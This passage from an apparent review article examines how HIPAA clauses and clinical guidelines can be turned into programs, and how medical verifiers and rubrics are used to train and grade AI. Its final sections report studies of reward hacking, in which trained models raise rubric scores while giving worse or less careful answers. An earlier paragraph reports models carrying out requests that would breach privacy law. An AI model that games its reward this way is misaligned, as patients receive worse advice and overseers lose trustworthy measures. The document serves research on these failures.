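Without five long clauses about authorisation forms and patients' requests for their own records, the 80% figure would fall to 73%. Those clauses contain 314 of the 881 atoms and nearly half of the atoms that better records would make objective. The figure also does not mean that a program could decide 80% of disclosures, since a single unsettled atom can hold up a verdict. Garg and colleagues point out that a better estimate would need data on how often each clause applies. The clause that permits disclosures for treatment, payment and healthcare operations covers many of a hospital's routine disclosures, and two of its six atoms would remain subjective.

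Five of the six clauses at the bottom of the table consist of a single subjective atom, but that atom can decide a case. For example, one clause lets emergency medical staff report a crime to the police, and one of these five removes that permission if the staff believe that the emergency resulted from abuse, neglect or domestic violence. The sixth clause has four atoms and covers listing patients in a hospital's directory when they are too ill to be asked.

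Legislators can reduce the need for judgement by making a clause depend on a statement instead of a belief. Under section 164.512(f)(3)(ii), a hospital may give police information about a crime victim who is unable to agree if the official "represents" that the police need it and won't use it against the victim, and other conditions are met. A signed form could record the official's statement. Yet Garg and colleagues count only one of this clause's nine subjective atoms as convertible, so their total of 402 may be too low.

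Converting an atom also changes what the program checks. If senders label each message with its purpose, the program checks the label rather than the actual purpose. An employee who looks up a neighbour's records could label the request "treatment", and the program would wrongly pass it. Garg and colleagues acknowledge that labels may not match a message's content. Better records save auditors from judging every case, but someone still has to check whether the labels are true.

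### What language models change

Some atoms, such as whether Bob's message contains Alice's medical record, were subjective in 2011 only because computers couldn't reliably read ordinary prose. A language model can now read the message and answer, and experts can measure its accuracy on a sample of messages.

Other atoms depend on facts that may not be written down anywhere. Whether a reply was feasible on day 3 depends on what else the records department had to do. A model could search a dead patient's notes for signs that a doctor suspected a crime. If the notes contain none, the model might still judge the death suspicious, but that wouldn't show that anyone at the hospital suspected a crime.

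A model can still give an answer for every atom, so the problem becomes wrong answers instead of missing ones. The 2011 algorithm leaves three visible gaps in Alice's case. A model would fill all three, but if it answered each question correctly 95% of the time, with independent errors, it would get all three right only 86% of the time.

*PrivaCI-Bench* (Li, Hu and colleagues, 2025) tested models on about 210 real court cases involving HIPAA. The models had to decide whether HIPAA permitted the disclosure, prohibited it or didn't apply. With a simple prompt, accuracy ranged from 46% for Mistral-7B, a small model, to 89% for DeepSeek R1. Asking for step-by-step analysis raised Mistral-7B's accuracy to 61% but lowered DeepSeek R1's to 82%. Current models are much stronger, so these scores probably understate what AI can now do. But some of the cases may have been in the models' training data,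 which would inflate the scores.

The test also can't show how often a model would miss a violation. Only 19 of the disclosures were prohibited, while 86 were permitted and 106 fell outside HIPAA. A model that missed all 19 violations but classified every other case correctly would score 91%, higher than any model tested. Even if a model caught all 19, the 95% upper confidence bound on its miss rate in similar cases would be about 15%.

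Combining models with structured rules seems to help. When Li and colleagues gave models the correct sender, recipient, subject, type of information and purpose for each case, accuracy on HIPAA cases rose markedly. Adding the text of the applicable provisions raised it further. In practice, a system would have to find all of this itself. The researchers tested this skill with multiple-choice questions about HIPAA cases. Five models averaged 92% on the easy version but 67% when the wrong options were close in meaning to the right one.

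A model that can judge a disclosure when asked may still disclose information unlawfully while doing other work. *Addressing Benchmarking Gaps in Large Language Models for Health and Medicine* (2025) describes a test of 15 models on requests that would breach HIPAA or the GDPR if carried out as written. The models carried out the requests 86% of the time when told to output only the text, and 84% without that instruction. Telling them to follow both laws reduced the violations but didn't eliminate them. A hospital that uses a model to write its messages would therefore need a separate check on what it sends.

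In more recent work on HIPAA, Guliani and colleagues used language models to extract structured rules from the law and then to answer compliance questions with them. A grading model preferred these answers to those based on an earlier method's rules in 74% of comparisons when the system retrieved one rule per question, and in 84% when it retrieved ten. These figures don't measure how often a privacy lawyer would have agreed with the answers.

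## Can clinical guidelines be run as programs?

A clinical guideline is a set of recommendations, usually from a medical society or a public body, on how to diagnose or treat a condition. Many recommendations already read like code, such as "if a patient has certain findings, offer a certain test." Many HIPAA conditions need human judgement, partly because they depend on what somebody believed. Guideline recommendations do so less often and depend mostly on ages, symptoms and test results. Guidelines are therefore promising candidates for encoding, and doctors and programmers have worked on encoding them for more than thirty years.

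Arden Syntax, a language from the early 1990s, stores each medical decision as a separate module, such as an alert that appears when a laboratory result crosses a threshold. PROforma and GLIF, which followed later in the decade, can represent a whole guideline as a network of decisions and actions. Arden Syntax had no shared format for patient data, so a hospital that borrowed a module had to rewrite the database queries for its own system. The current standard, Clinical Quality Language (CQL), works with several common record formats. *Neuro-Symbolic Resolution of Recommendation Conflicts in Multimorbidity Clinical Guidelines* (Xie and Du, 2026) reports that American programmes that measure quality of care have widely adopted CQL.

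Even with a better language, someone still has to decide what a phrase such as "high risk" means, write the condition as logic and match each term to a standard medical code. This takes both clinical and programming expertise. *PathWISE* (Abioye, Khan and colleagues, 2026) reports that experts had to help write 296 rules in CAREPATH, a project on patients with several long-term diseases. Each time a guideline changes, people have to redo part of this work.

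### Translating NICE guidelines

In *Automatic Conversion of NICE Guidelines to an Executable Computational Model*, Gupta, Prociuk and colleagues (2026) used a language model, Claude Opus 4.5, to translate cancer guidelines into an answer set program. The guidelines came from the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), which covers England and Wales. The program is closely related to the Prolog program for the British Nationality Act. A solver applies its rules to a patient's facts and works out which recommendations follow.

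One recommendation tells doctors to consider an urgent CT scan for people aged 60 and over who have lost weight and have at least one of seven other symptoms. The model encodes it in three steps:

1. It lists the medical terms, called constants, and sorts them into categories. "Weight loss" and "back pain" are symptoms, "CT" is a type of imaging, "60" is information about the patient, and "urgent" is a general finding.
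2. It defines the predicates that the rules will need, such as have(*symptom*) and consider(*imaging*, *finding*).
3. It combines these into a rule.

In plain notation, the rule is:

- consider(CT, urgent) if
- the patient is at least 60, and
- have(weight loss), and
- at least one of the seven other symptoms is present, for example have(nausea) or have(back pain).

To apply the program, the model reads a description of a patient and writes down the facts that the rules use. A 64-year-old with weight loss and back pain meets all three conditions, so the solver concludes that the doctor should consider an urgent scan. For a 58-year-old with the same symptoms, the rule produces no recommendation.

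The example makes the task look easier than it is, because it was one of six worked examples in the model's prompt. Even so, the published rule omits the full recommendation's two-week timeframe for the scan and the option of an urgent ultrasound where CT isn't available.

The model produced 40 rules on pancreatic cancer and 56 on lung cancer. Three clinicians independently compared each rule with its source and marked it as correct, incorrect, incomplete or containing invented content. They also noted recommendations that had produced no rule. On average, they rated only about 55% of the lung cancer translations as correct. The pancreatic results were better, but all six worked examples came from the pancreatic guidance, so the lung figure better indicates how the method would do on a new guideline. Dividing the task into three steps gave no clear benefit for lung cancer either. A single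 prompt with the same examples scored 58%, a difference well within chance.

The model's most common mistake was dropping a qualifier from an otherwise sensible rule. It sometimes left out "urgent", or wrote that a patient needed surveillance without naming the disease. If the rule omits "urgent", a verifier will pass a scan done three months later. The model rarely invented content. It did so once in the pancreatic rules, when it wrote "pancreatic protocol CT", a specialised scan, where the guideline had only "CT".

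The model also had difficulty representing the order of events. One recommendation is to offer a scan before draining the bile duct, and the model consistently failed to represent the drainage as a separate action. It left other statements untranslated, such as one that every cancer alliance should have a system of rapid access to PET-CT scanning. That duty falls on an organisation, so no patient's record could show whether anyone had fulfilled it.

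To test the pancreatic program, oncologists wrote descriptions of 20 patients, based on real cases. Gupta and colleagues compared the program's recommendations with a list that clinicians had validated. On average, about one in ten of the program's recommendations was unwarranted (89% precision), and it missed nearly a quarter of those that applied (77% recall), for an F1 of 82.5%. The researchers attribute most of these errors to the model misreading the descriptions, not to the rules. The 20 patients triggered only about 64% of the rules, so the rest were not tested.

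The results for individual patients show that the errors were systematic. The program missed one rule for all seven patients it should have applied to, which accounts for seven of its 18 misses. A tired doctor might occasionally forget a test, but a program with a fault like this omits it every time. If a hospital used the program as a verifier, every doctor who left out that step would get a false pass. But an error this regular is easier to find and fix than occasional forgetfulness.

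Missing records cause the same problem as in the Nationality Act program. One NICE rule is to offer a CT scan to people who have pancreatic abnormalities but no jaundice. If nobody recorded whether a patient had jaundice, the program treats the patient as having none. Gupta and colleagues conclude that the system isn't ready for clinical use and that experts will have to keep reviewing both the rules and the facts.

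### How much of a guideline can become a rule

Abioye and colleagues tried to measure how much of a guideline is computable. They had language models convert the flowcharts of five British cancer pathways, most of which guide referrals and tests, into CQL. For each box in a chart, a model judged whether code could express the content without adding assumptions. Claude Sonnet passed 89 of 182 boxes (49%), while Gemini passed only 11 of 183 (6%). The share depends heavily on how strict the judge is, so neither figure reliably measures how much of the pathways is computable.

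The models agreed more that the obstacle was ambiguity, which accounted for 431 of the 544 problems they recorded across all runs. One example was "high risk of lung cancer" with no threshold. Some information appeared only as colour. Red boxes in the lung pathway marked treatment milestones on days 28 and 49, but the text contained no corresponding rule.

All of the resulting programs compiled, meaning the computer accepted them as valid code. This is weak evidence of quality, because the system writes "false" for any box it can't translate, so a program can run without errors while containing conditions that no patient could meet. The system does flag these gaps. When Abioye and colleagues tried the programs on 25 invented patients, the programs gave the right recommendation for 18 and returned questions for a clinician for the other seven.

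Other projects leave out the parts that are hard to encode. *MedGuideX* (2026) describes a system that turns recommendations into Python functions but discards any that don't contain a concrete action or can't take the form "if this condition, then this action". Accuracy figures for such functions apply only to the recommendations the system keeps.

Even in guidelines with clear branches, some criteria are harder to apply than others. In *CPGPrompt*, Deng, Martin and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o, by now an old model, answer yes-or-no questions at each branch of a decision tree. It never missed a patient who needed a referral. But its F1 score for choosing the exact pathway was 0.77 for prostate cancer, where the criteria include laboratory values, and 0.72 for back pain, where they include how long the pain has lasted. For headaches, where the model often had to recognise that a symptom was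 absent, the score was 0.47.

### Letting the rules decide

A language model can misread a patient's record, or read it correctly and then follow the wrong branch of the guideline. *More Reasoning Is Not Always Better* (Lu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) describes MedDEx, a system designed to prevent the second error. A model reads the record and fills in fixed fields, such as whether the patient has had surgery. A rule program then follows the guideline's decision tree to a branch, which is always the same for the same field values. The model writes a treatment plan using only the guidance for that branch.

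The table gives results for Qwen3-8B, a small open model. All scores are out of 100, and the last two rows are for records in English.

| Test | Qwen3-8B alone | Qwen3-8B in MedDEx |
|---|---|---|
| Reaching the guideline's conclusion, invented patients | 83.2 | 96.3 |
| Multiple-choice questions on cancer guidelines | 68.8 | 69.7 |
| Exact cancer stage, real records | 3.4 | 31.9 |
| Agreement with the doctor's treatment plan, real records | 49.6 | 55.8 |

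The test in the first row comes from *Benchmarking Clinical Decision Pathway Adherence in Large Language Models* (Chen, Jiang and colleagues, 2026). They used GPT-5.2 to turn 2,274 English and Chinese guidelines into decision trees, list every route through each tree and invent a patient for each route. Lu and colleagues compiled MedDEx's rules from the same trees, so the rules were guaranteed to match the answer key. The 96.3 therefore mainly measures how well a small model fills in the fields when the rules contain no encoding errors. A hospital would also have to account for those errors, which were frequent in the NICE lung cancer rules.

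The multiple-choice questions come from *MedGUIDE* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2025) and are based on decision trees from the National Comprehensive Cancer Network (NCCN), an American alliance of cancer centres. MedDEx gained less than a point on these questions. Lu and colleagues explain that the rules often leave several options open, so the model still has to choose.

On the real records, the results depended heavily on how well the model read them. Doctors stage lung cancer with three categories: T for the size and extent of the tumour, N for the lymph nodes and M for spread to other parts of the body. MedDEx has the model extract the evidence and a program apply the staging rules, so even a perfect program can't recover a fact that the model missed. With another small model, Qwen2.5-7B, MedDEx got T right in 52% of English records, N in 71% and M in 67%. All three were right in 27% of cases,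 close to the roughly 25% expected if the errors were independent. Across three small models and two languages, the full stage was correct in 18% to 32% of cases.

Rules helped when Lu and colleagues gave a rule program and a language model the same patient information and the correct stage. Each had to pick one of nine treatment scenarios, and the researchers compared its choice with the one implied by the doctor's plan. The program matched the doctor's plan in 80% of cases, and the model did so in 60% with its best prompt. Asking the model to reason step by step, showing it nine worked examples or taking a vote among five answers didn't raise its score. But the program needed good input. When it had to work from a free-text summary and a stage that the model had guessed, its agreement with the doctors' plans fell from 67% to 25%.

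### Would larger models need the rules?

Lu and colleagues tested models with only 7 or 8 billion parameters, far smaller than the leading systems. Larger models might make fewer errors and gain less from a rule program. The researchers didn't run MedDEx with a larger model, but other experiments show how well larger models apply guidelines themselves.

Chen and colleagues gave models the full text of a guideline and a summary of a patient. GPT-5.4 reached the right outcome in 63% of cases, Gemini 3.1 Pro in 65% and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 75%. Under the same scoring, which is stricter than what Lu and colleagues used, Qwen3-8B reached 61%, so the three much larger models scored only 2 to 14 points higher. When the models had to question the patient one item at a time, GPT-5.4 scored 24%, Gemini 3.1 Pro 29% and Claude Sonnet 4.6 45%. Part of that drop came from conversations that a model didn't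 complete in the required format, which happened in about a quarter of GPT-5.4's cases.

Some models also reached the right outcome while skipping steps or taking them in a different order. Chen and colleagues count this as a failure to follow the guideline, since a skipped step can make a decision unsafe even when the outcome looks correct. Newer models can also reach a correct diagnosis while omitting parts of the procedure. In the 333 simulated consultations reported in *KlinikeBench* (2026), Claude Opus 5 gave the correct diagnosis 90.7% of the time, but it also asked every required question and took every required action in only 29.4%. GPT-6 Astra scored 87.4% and 24.3%. The test doesn't measure adherence to any particular guideline.

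A model may identify the relevant content of a guideline and still not apply it. *A Decade-Scale Benchmark Evaluating LLMs' Clinical Practice Guidelines Detection and Adherence* (2026) covers 32,155 recommendations and models up to GPT-5. It found that the models identified relevant content more often than they followed it.

Staging remains hard for large models too. In *Patient-specific rubric-based evaluation of large language models across longitudinal cancer care*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested 30 models on the records of 405 patients with nasopharyngeal cancer, which starts behind the nose. The best score for staging decisions was 56 out of 100, compared with 95 for diagnosis. GPT-5.1 scored 90 for finding and using the relevant evidence during staging, but 54 for the decision itself. MedDEx uses a program to turn evidence into a stage, and large models might benefit from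 the same division of labour. That would need a direct test, since the cancer and the scoring differ from those in the MedDEx experiments.

### When two guidelines disagree

Most guidelines cover one disease, but many patients have several. Xie and Du cite a review that sorted recommendations from guidelines on preventing heart disease into 124 groups and found consistent advice in only 44. Their own work covers 12 Chinese guidelines on SGLT2 inhibitors, diabetes drugs that also protect the heart and kidneys.

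Researchers encode each recommendation as a condition *C* and an action *A*. Two recommendations conflict if one permits a drug that the other prohibits and some patient could meet both conditions. To check for such a patient, they give "*C*₁ and *C*₂" to Z3, a solver that either finds values that make a formula true or shows that none exist. Suppose one guideline recommends a drug for diabetic patients whose kidney function, measured as eGFR, is between 30 and 45, and another prohibits it for patients with symptoms of low blood pressure. Z3 can find values that meet both conditions, such as a diabetic patient with an eGFR of 40 and symptoms of low blood pressure, so the recommendations conflict.

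The solver can also determine how two groups of patients relate. If it can't find anyone who meets *C*₁ but not *C*₂, everyone in the first group belongs to the second. If the reverse also holds, the groups are identical. Xie and Du sort the disagreements this way:

| Patients covered by the two recommendations | Example | Pairs |
|---|---|---|
| The same group | Continue or stop the drug when eGFR is below 15 or the patient is on dialysis | 37 |
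| One group inside the other | Never give metformin when eGFR is below 30; avoid it when eGFR is below 45 | 115 |
| Groups that partly overlap | Recommend the drug for diabetes with reduced kidney function; prohibit it when low blood pressure causes symptoms | 2,442 |

More than nine in ten disagreements therefore appear only in patients who belong to both groups, and someone writing a guideline for a single disease could easily overlook them. But the total probably exaggerates how often doctors face a real dilemma, because one prohibition can clash with dozens of recommendations and each clash counts as a separate pair. Many doctors would also let a prohibition override a recommendation, and a program could do the same with a ranking like the one in the telecoms example. The solver also has no data on how many real patients fall into each overlap.

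Where no ranking is obvious, the solver can only report the conflict. For example, stopping the drug protects a patient from dangerously low blood pressure but ends its long-term protection of the kidneys. Someone has to weigh the two, and the answer may differ between patients. In Canada, expert panels reconcile heart disease guidelines by hand.

Language models on their own were poor at spotting these conflicts. On a test of 226 pairs of recommendations, GPT-5 found 19% of the conflicts, with an F1 of 0.298. The full system, which used DeepSeek-V3.1 to encode the recommendations and Z3 to compare them, found 90%, with an F1 of 0.861. The test favours the system somewhat, because Xie and Du built it from the system's own output and then had experts correct the labels. Conflicts that never appeared in that output would be missing from the test.

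Errors in the encoding can also make the solver's answers wrong. An expert checked 565 encoded rules and found 80.1% exactly right. In more than half of the faulty ones, the model had lost context that the guideline gave elsewhere. For example, a recommendation under the heading "Treatment for T2DM" (type 2 diabetes) could become a rule for all patients. Z3 would then report conflicts for patients the recommendation was not meant to cover. Xie and Du corrected these errors by hand before counting the pairs in the table.

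### From following the guideline to good care

*CancerGUIDE* (Unell, Codella and colleagues, 2025) cites studies in which cancer patients whose treatment followed guidelines tended to live longer. This doesn't prove that following the guidelines caused the difference, because a patient too frail for surgery may receive less treatment than recommended and also die sooner. Still, guidelines summarise more evidence than any one doctor can read, so it makes sense for a verifier to flag unexplained departures from them.

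Checking records against a guideline is difficult because a departure can be correct, and the wording of many recommendations allows for this. If NICE recommends that doctors *offer* a scan, the patient can decline it. If the recommendation is to *consider* a scan, as in the rule for people over 60, a doctor who thinks about it and decides against it has followed the guideline. "Consider" is then a subjective predicate, and a record without a scan can't show whether the doctor weighed the option or forgot it. A verifier that fails every such record is stricter than the guideline, and passing them all would leave the recommendation unchecked.

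Guidelines also go out of date. The pancreatic cancer guideline that Gupta and colleagues encoded was published by NICE in February 2018. If later trials favour a different treatment, even a perfect encoding will keep recommending the old one, and a doctor who follows the new evidence will fail the check. Recommendations also differ between regions, partly because hospitals have different resources.

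Patients' preferences are harder still to encode. Two people with the same tumour may reasonably choose differently between a longer life and fewer side effects. Unell and colleagues note that doctors' decisions also reflect which drugs are available, local protocols and their own experience. They therefore asked 13 oncologists to trace 121 lung cancer patients through the NCCN guideline, rather than treating the care those patients had received as the correct answer. This took more than 130 hours, or over an hour per patient, which is too long for experts to do routinely.

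A system's score depends on what its answers are compared with. MedDEx with Qwen3-8B scored 96 for agreement with guideline conclusions on invented patients, but 61 to 63 for agreement with doctors' plans on real patients when given the correct stage. Some of that gap comes from the model's mistakes, and some may come from doctors who made mistakes or had good reasons to depart from the guideline. Lu and colleagues had no independent experts judge the plans, so their study can't show how much each contributed. The same uncertainty affects anyone who trains or grades a medical model against a guideline.

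When a doctor or an AI system departs from the guideline, a verifier could require the record to contain a reason, such as "patient declined chemotherapy", instead of failing the work outright. Someone would still have to ask the patient to find out whether they understood the choice and really made it.

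## Can medical verifiers be used to train and grade AI?

Developers can use a verifier to check finished work, train a model, and compare models. The verifier's errors matter more in training, because the model makes many thousands of attempts and learns whatever behavior passes.

### Training on a verifier's verdicts

In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, the model answers the same question several times and a verifier scores each answer. The training program then adjusts the model to make answers like the high-scoring ones more likely. A widely used method, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), compares each answer's reward with the rest of its group:

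- advantage = (reward − group average) ÷ group standard deviation

Suppose the model answers a question eight times and gets it right twice, with a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.46. Each right answer has an advantage of about 1.6 and becomes more likely, while each wrong one has an advantage of about −0.5 and becomes less likely. If all eight answers are right or all eight are wrong, the model learns nothing from that question.

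Developers previously relied on human feedback. People compared answers, a second model learned to predict their preferences, and its predictions served as the reward. *G3PO* (Pronesti, Miculescu and colleagues, 2026) attributes the move away from this method partly to reward hacking, in which a model raises its reward without getting better at what the reward is meant to measure. In mathematics and programming, developers could instead use answer keys and test suites, whose results don't depend on how confident an answer sounds.

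Some medical questions also have one checkable answer, but a parent's question about a feverish baby has many acceptable answers and many bad ones, so researchers have tried several substitutes for a test suite.

### Exam answers, rubrics and fact checks

Exam questions are the closest substitute, because they come with an answer key. Pronesti and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on about 23,500 multiple-choice medical questions. Its average accuracy on four medical and biology tests rose from 60.0% to 62.7%. But an exam question usually supplies the relevant findings, which a doctor often has to ask for. A model can also pick the right option for a bad reason.

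Outcome scoring checks only the final answer. Process scoring also rates the steps that led to it, usually with another trained model. When Pronesti and colleagues rewarded a model for its process scores without checking correctness, its answers to the medical tests were unparsable or inconclusive. They got the best result, 65.2%, by ranking every correct answer above every incorrect one and using process scores only to order answers within each group.

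Rubrics can be used to grade answers to open-ended questions. An answer usually earns points for each criterion it meets and loses points for each listed fault, and its score is the total divided by the maximum possible. The weakness of rubrics is that experts have to anticipate what could go wrong.

Farrow, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When Rubrics Fail*, tested this by having a model insert a single medical error into an answer without seeing the rubric. The same grader then scored both versions. Clinical reviewers checked a sample of 117 pairs, and in 80% of their reviews they judged that the error would change the diagnosis or treatment. But the two versions often received the same score. In one example, a hundredfold change in a dose made almost no difference to the score.

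Criteria that name specific facts help rubrics distinguish correct answers from subtly false ones. When Farrow and colleagues compared such answers in a separate test, detailed rubrics gave the correct answer the higher score about 79% of the time, counting ties as half. Without the criteria that checked facts, this figure fell to 66%, and ties rose from under 4% to 39%.

A verifier can also check an answer's claims against published evidence. In *Counterfactual Self-Evolving Agents for Evidence-Grounded Reasoning*, Han, Wang and colleagues (2026) built one to check invented variations on a patient's case. It searches medical papers, drug labels and guidelines, then returns "pass", "flag" or "reject". In Farrow and colleagues' experiments, fact checks against retrieved evidence caught some errors that the rubrics had missed, but they also flagged some of the original answers. Some of those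 flags may be correct, since a model wrote the original answers too.

### Med-TIV: a verifier that searches

Developers can also train the verifier itself. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Medical Reasoning Verification via Tool-Integrated Reinforcement Learning*, introduced Med-TIV in January 2026. It reads a medical question and another model's step-by-step answer, then works as follows:

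1. It analyses the reasoning and writes a search query about a claim it wants to check.
2. A search engine returns passages from medical textbooks and summaries of research papers.
3. It reads the passages and either searches again or gives a verdict of 1 (no errors) or 0 (at least one error).

The verifier also learns by reinforcement. It judges each answer eight times and earns a reward each time its verdict matches the label in the training data and its output follows the required format. The training program discards examples on which all eight attempts earn the same reward, because the verifier can't learn from them. Each of the two training rounds uses 20,000 examples.

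To test Med-TIV, the researchers had Qwen2.5-7B answer each question up to 32 times. Med-TIV removed the answers it classified as wrong, and the most common remaining answer was used. On MedQA, a set of medical exam questions, accuracy rose from 61.0% for a single attempt to 75.3%. A simple vote without Med-TIV reached 66.4%, so Med-TIV accounts for about nine points of the gain. On the harder MedXpertQA, accuracy rose only from 12.2% to 16.0%.

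Some of that gain may come from the verifier's own medical knowledge. The verifier was trained from Llama3.1-8B, which scores 70.9% on MedQA by itself. Still, a verifier built from Qwen2.5-7B, the same model that wrote the answers, reached 72.4%. Stronger models benefited less, and with the larger Qwen2.5-32B, Med-TIV beat a simple vote by only 0.7 points.

Search contributed little to the result. In a separate comparison, a verifier trained without search raised MedQA accuracy to 69.6%, and adding search raised it to 70.5%. The training rewards only the verdict and its format, so nothing directly teaches the verifier when to search or what to look for. Search may matter more for new treatments or rare diseases, but Zhang and colleagues note that their collection of texts may cover these poorly.

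### How far physicians agree

Unlike exam answers, which can be checked against a key, open-ended medical advice is usually judged against a physician's opinion. The best-known test of such advice is HealthBench, which OpenAI released in 2025. It has 5,000 health conversations and 48,562 physician-written criteria, according to *EvidenceAgentBench* (2026), and GPT-4.1 grades the answers.

HealthBench also includes 60,896 judgements in which physicians decided whether an answer met one of 34 general criteria, such as making an emergency referral clear. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) found that physicians disagreed in 22.5% of cases, most of which had only two graders. Much of the 77.5% agreement could arise by chance. The physicians marked criteria as met 77% of the time, and two people ticking boxes at random at that rate would agree in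 about 65% of cases.

How strict each physician was explained only 2.4% of the variation in verdicts, and the criterion explained 15.8%. Most of the rest depended on the particular case. Physicians disagreed in 28% of cases where the conversation lacked information or was unclear, and in 13% of cases with no uncertainty. Surprisingly, the rate was also 13% where the medicine itself was uncertain. Better-written cases could therefore reduce disagreement, but probably not by much, because these categories explained only about 3% of the variation in disagreement.

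Researchers compare graders using macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for "met" and "not met". GPT-4.1 scored 0.709 against HealthBench's physicians, agreeing with them about as well as they agreed with one another. *MeditronFO* (2026) reports 0.698 for a newer grader, Gemma-4-31B, and 0.672 for the physicians. *JHealthBench-L* (2026), a Japanese successor to HealthBench, found that physicians scored higher than its graders on a small subset of cases, at 0.728 compared with about 0.67.

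These figures limit what a verifier's score can mean. When two physicians disagree, any verdict contradicts one of them, so even an ideal grader would fall short of a perfect score. A pass on a disputed criterion means that this grader would accept the answer, but another competent judge might not. A model that matches the physicians' average agreement is still not equivalent to a group of physicians, because it can repeat the same mistake throughout, as the pancreatic cancer program did.

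The choice of grader can also change a model's score substantially, so a lead of a few points can depend on which grader was used. When Gemma-4-31B graded a model on HealthBench, the score was 6.9 points higher than the one OpenAI had reported for the same model using GPT-4.1, and 11.6 points higher on the hardest questions. *ClinConsensus* (2026), a Chinese successor to HealthBench, reports that GPT-5.1 marked fewer criteria as met than the team's own grader did for each of 11 models, and that some models changed rank.

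Other 2026 tests change how answers are scored. *InclusionMed* (2026) describes two of them, HealthBench Professional and PhysicianBench. HealthBench Professional has 525 cases based on clinicians' own questions and adjusts scores for length, because longer answers can influence automated graders. PhysicianBench has AI agents work in simulated patient records. Programs check the agent's changes to the record, rubrics cover its reasoning and notes, and the agent passes a case only if it passes every check. JHealthBench-L combined two physicians' verdicts into an agreed reference. Each physician matched this reference better than they matched each other, as one would expect, but producing it takes extra expert time.

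### The right action by an unreliable route

Even when a task has an exact score, training can produce a bad procedure. Murphy and Saenz (2026), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Turn Clinical Agents*, a study from November, built three simulated tasks in which an agent must ask about a patient before acting. The agent reviews medication refills, assesses chest or abdominal symptoms, or adjusts the dose of a blood thinner. At each turn it can ask for one finding or choose a final action. Its reward is:

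- reward = value of the action for this patient − 0.03 × number of questions

The value depends on the patient's true condition, which the agent can't see. Because the simulation is simple, Murphy and Saenz could calculate the best possible procedure exactly. They trained MedGemma-4B, a small medical model, on 300 cases per task and tested it on 60 new ones. The table gives results for the chest and abdominal task, where the best procedure uses 3.8 questions on average.

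| Training | Average reward | Questions per case | Moderate-risk cases solved near-optimally at least once in 12 tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.251 | 2.5 | 26% |
| Reward for the outcome only | 0.285 | 1.8 | 38% |
| Extra reward for informative questions | 0.313 | 2.1 | 67% |
| Separate training for asking and acting | 0.304 | 5.0 | 74% |

Outcome-only training raised the average reward but moved the agent further from the best procedure. One simulated patient with abdominal pain needed emergency treatment. The best procedure was to request four findings and then start that treatment, for a reward of 0.83. The trained agent most often asked one question and admitted the patient to hospital, for a reward of 0.17.

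The average reward on high-risk patients fell from 0.160 to 0.098, but this is weak evidence of harm because the test contained only two such patients. The reward on high-risk patients also fell in the refill task, though that result comes from a single training run. The agent in that task first learned from examples of careful questioning. Outcome-only training then raised its average reward from 0.318 to 0.431, but cut its questions from 2.8 to 1.3 per case and its reward on the seven high-risk patients from 0.195 to 0.032.

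The scoring formula correctly gives the careful procedure the highest possible average reward. But an agent can save 0.03 on any case by dropping a question, whereas finding a useful sequence of four questions takes luck. A single reward at the end also doesn't show which questions helped.

Murphy and Saenz addressed this by giving the agent a bonus for each question, based on how much the answer reduced uncertainty about the patient's condition. This helped in the chest and abdominal task. In the dosing task, where the best procedure asks 3.0 questions per case, the agent asked 1.2 with a small bonus, 2.7 with a medium one and 4.1 with a large one. The medium bonus brought the agent closest to the best procedure's number of questions but did not raise the average reward. Training the agent separately to ask and to act made it ask too many questions, including about patients with minor problems.

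Reinforcement learning also can't teach an action that the agent never tries. When the researchers removed all high-risk patients from the initial training examples, the agent never chose emergency treatment, so that choice could not be rewarded.

### Higher rubric scores, worse answers

A model trained with rubrics can exploit the grader's mistakes or the rubric's omissions to raise its score without improving. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) measured both by training Qwen2.5-7B on medical questions with either a weak grader, GPT-4o-mini, or a stronger one, GPT-OSS-120B. Three leading models served as a reference panel.

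At regular intervals, the researchers checked the criteria that the training grader had just started to accept. The share of these that all three panel members rejected rose from 39% to 65% during training with the weak grader, but stayed between 15% and 21% with the stronger one. Both graders mistakenly accepted answers that met only part of a criterion, merely implied the required point, or made a related but different one.

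A better grader didn't solve the second problem. After training with GPT-OSS-120B as the grader, the panel preferred the trained model's answers on 85.8% of questions when it used the rubric, but preferred the untrained model's answers on 78.4% when it didn't. On a seven-point scale, training raised completeness by 1.07 points but lowered factual correctness by 0.85 and conciseness by 2.91. About 90% of the rubric's weight rewarded including something, and less than 9% depended on being correct or leaving something out.

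*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) found a similar reversal with Qwen3-4B. Training raised the model's score on HealthBench's detailed criteria (coverage) from 26.6 to 32.1 but lowered its score on the general physician-written criteria (appropriateness) from 54.1 to 26.0. When told "My baby has a fever", the trained model wrote about 10,900 characters and failed both physician criteria for the case, including one against burying the referral in a long answer.

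The researchers found the incentive in the reward formula by editing the untrained model's answers. Mentioning a relevant item without analysing it raised the reward by 7.3 points, while deleting the most important advice lowered it by only 0.9. For example, if a rubric has ten criteria worth one point each, an answer that omits the emergency referral but meets the other nine still scores 90%.

A language model judged appropriateness, so these scores don't directly measure harm to patients. However, judges from two model families also preferred the untrained model's medical answers in 66% and 94% of comparisons made without a rubric.

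### Attempts to repair the reward

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* tested several changes to the reward. The most elaborate, ProRubric, rewrites the criteria into two to five groups, such as ruling out emergencies and deciding where to send the patient. An answer earns a group's points only if it meets every criterion in the group and avoids a stated failure, such as delaying urgent care.

| Reward used in training | Coverage | Appropriateness |
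|---|---|---|
| No training | 26.6 | 54.1 |
| Sum of separate criteria | 32.1 | 26.0 |
| Same sum, half the length limit | 30.4 | 27.1 |
| Same sum, different weights | 32.0 | 25.3 |
| Original criteria in all-or-nothing groups | 33.8 | 34.9 |
| Original criteria, one overall score | 34.9 | 36.7 |
| ProRubric | 35.0 | 36.8 |

Shorter answers barely helped, so length alone doesn't explain the loss. Grouping the original criteria recovered about a third of it, so adding up separate points causes part of the problem. Mahmoud and colleagues attribute the loss to what rubrics leave out. Both explanations can be true, since even ProRubric leaves appropriateness 17 points below the untrained model. A model can still make up for failing one group of criteria by gaining points in another.

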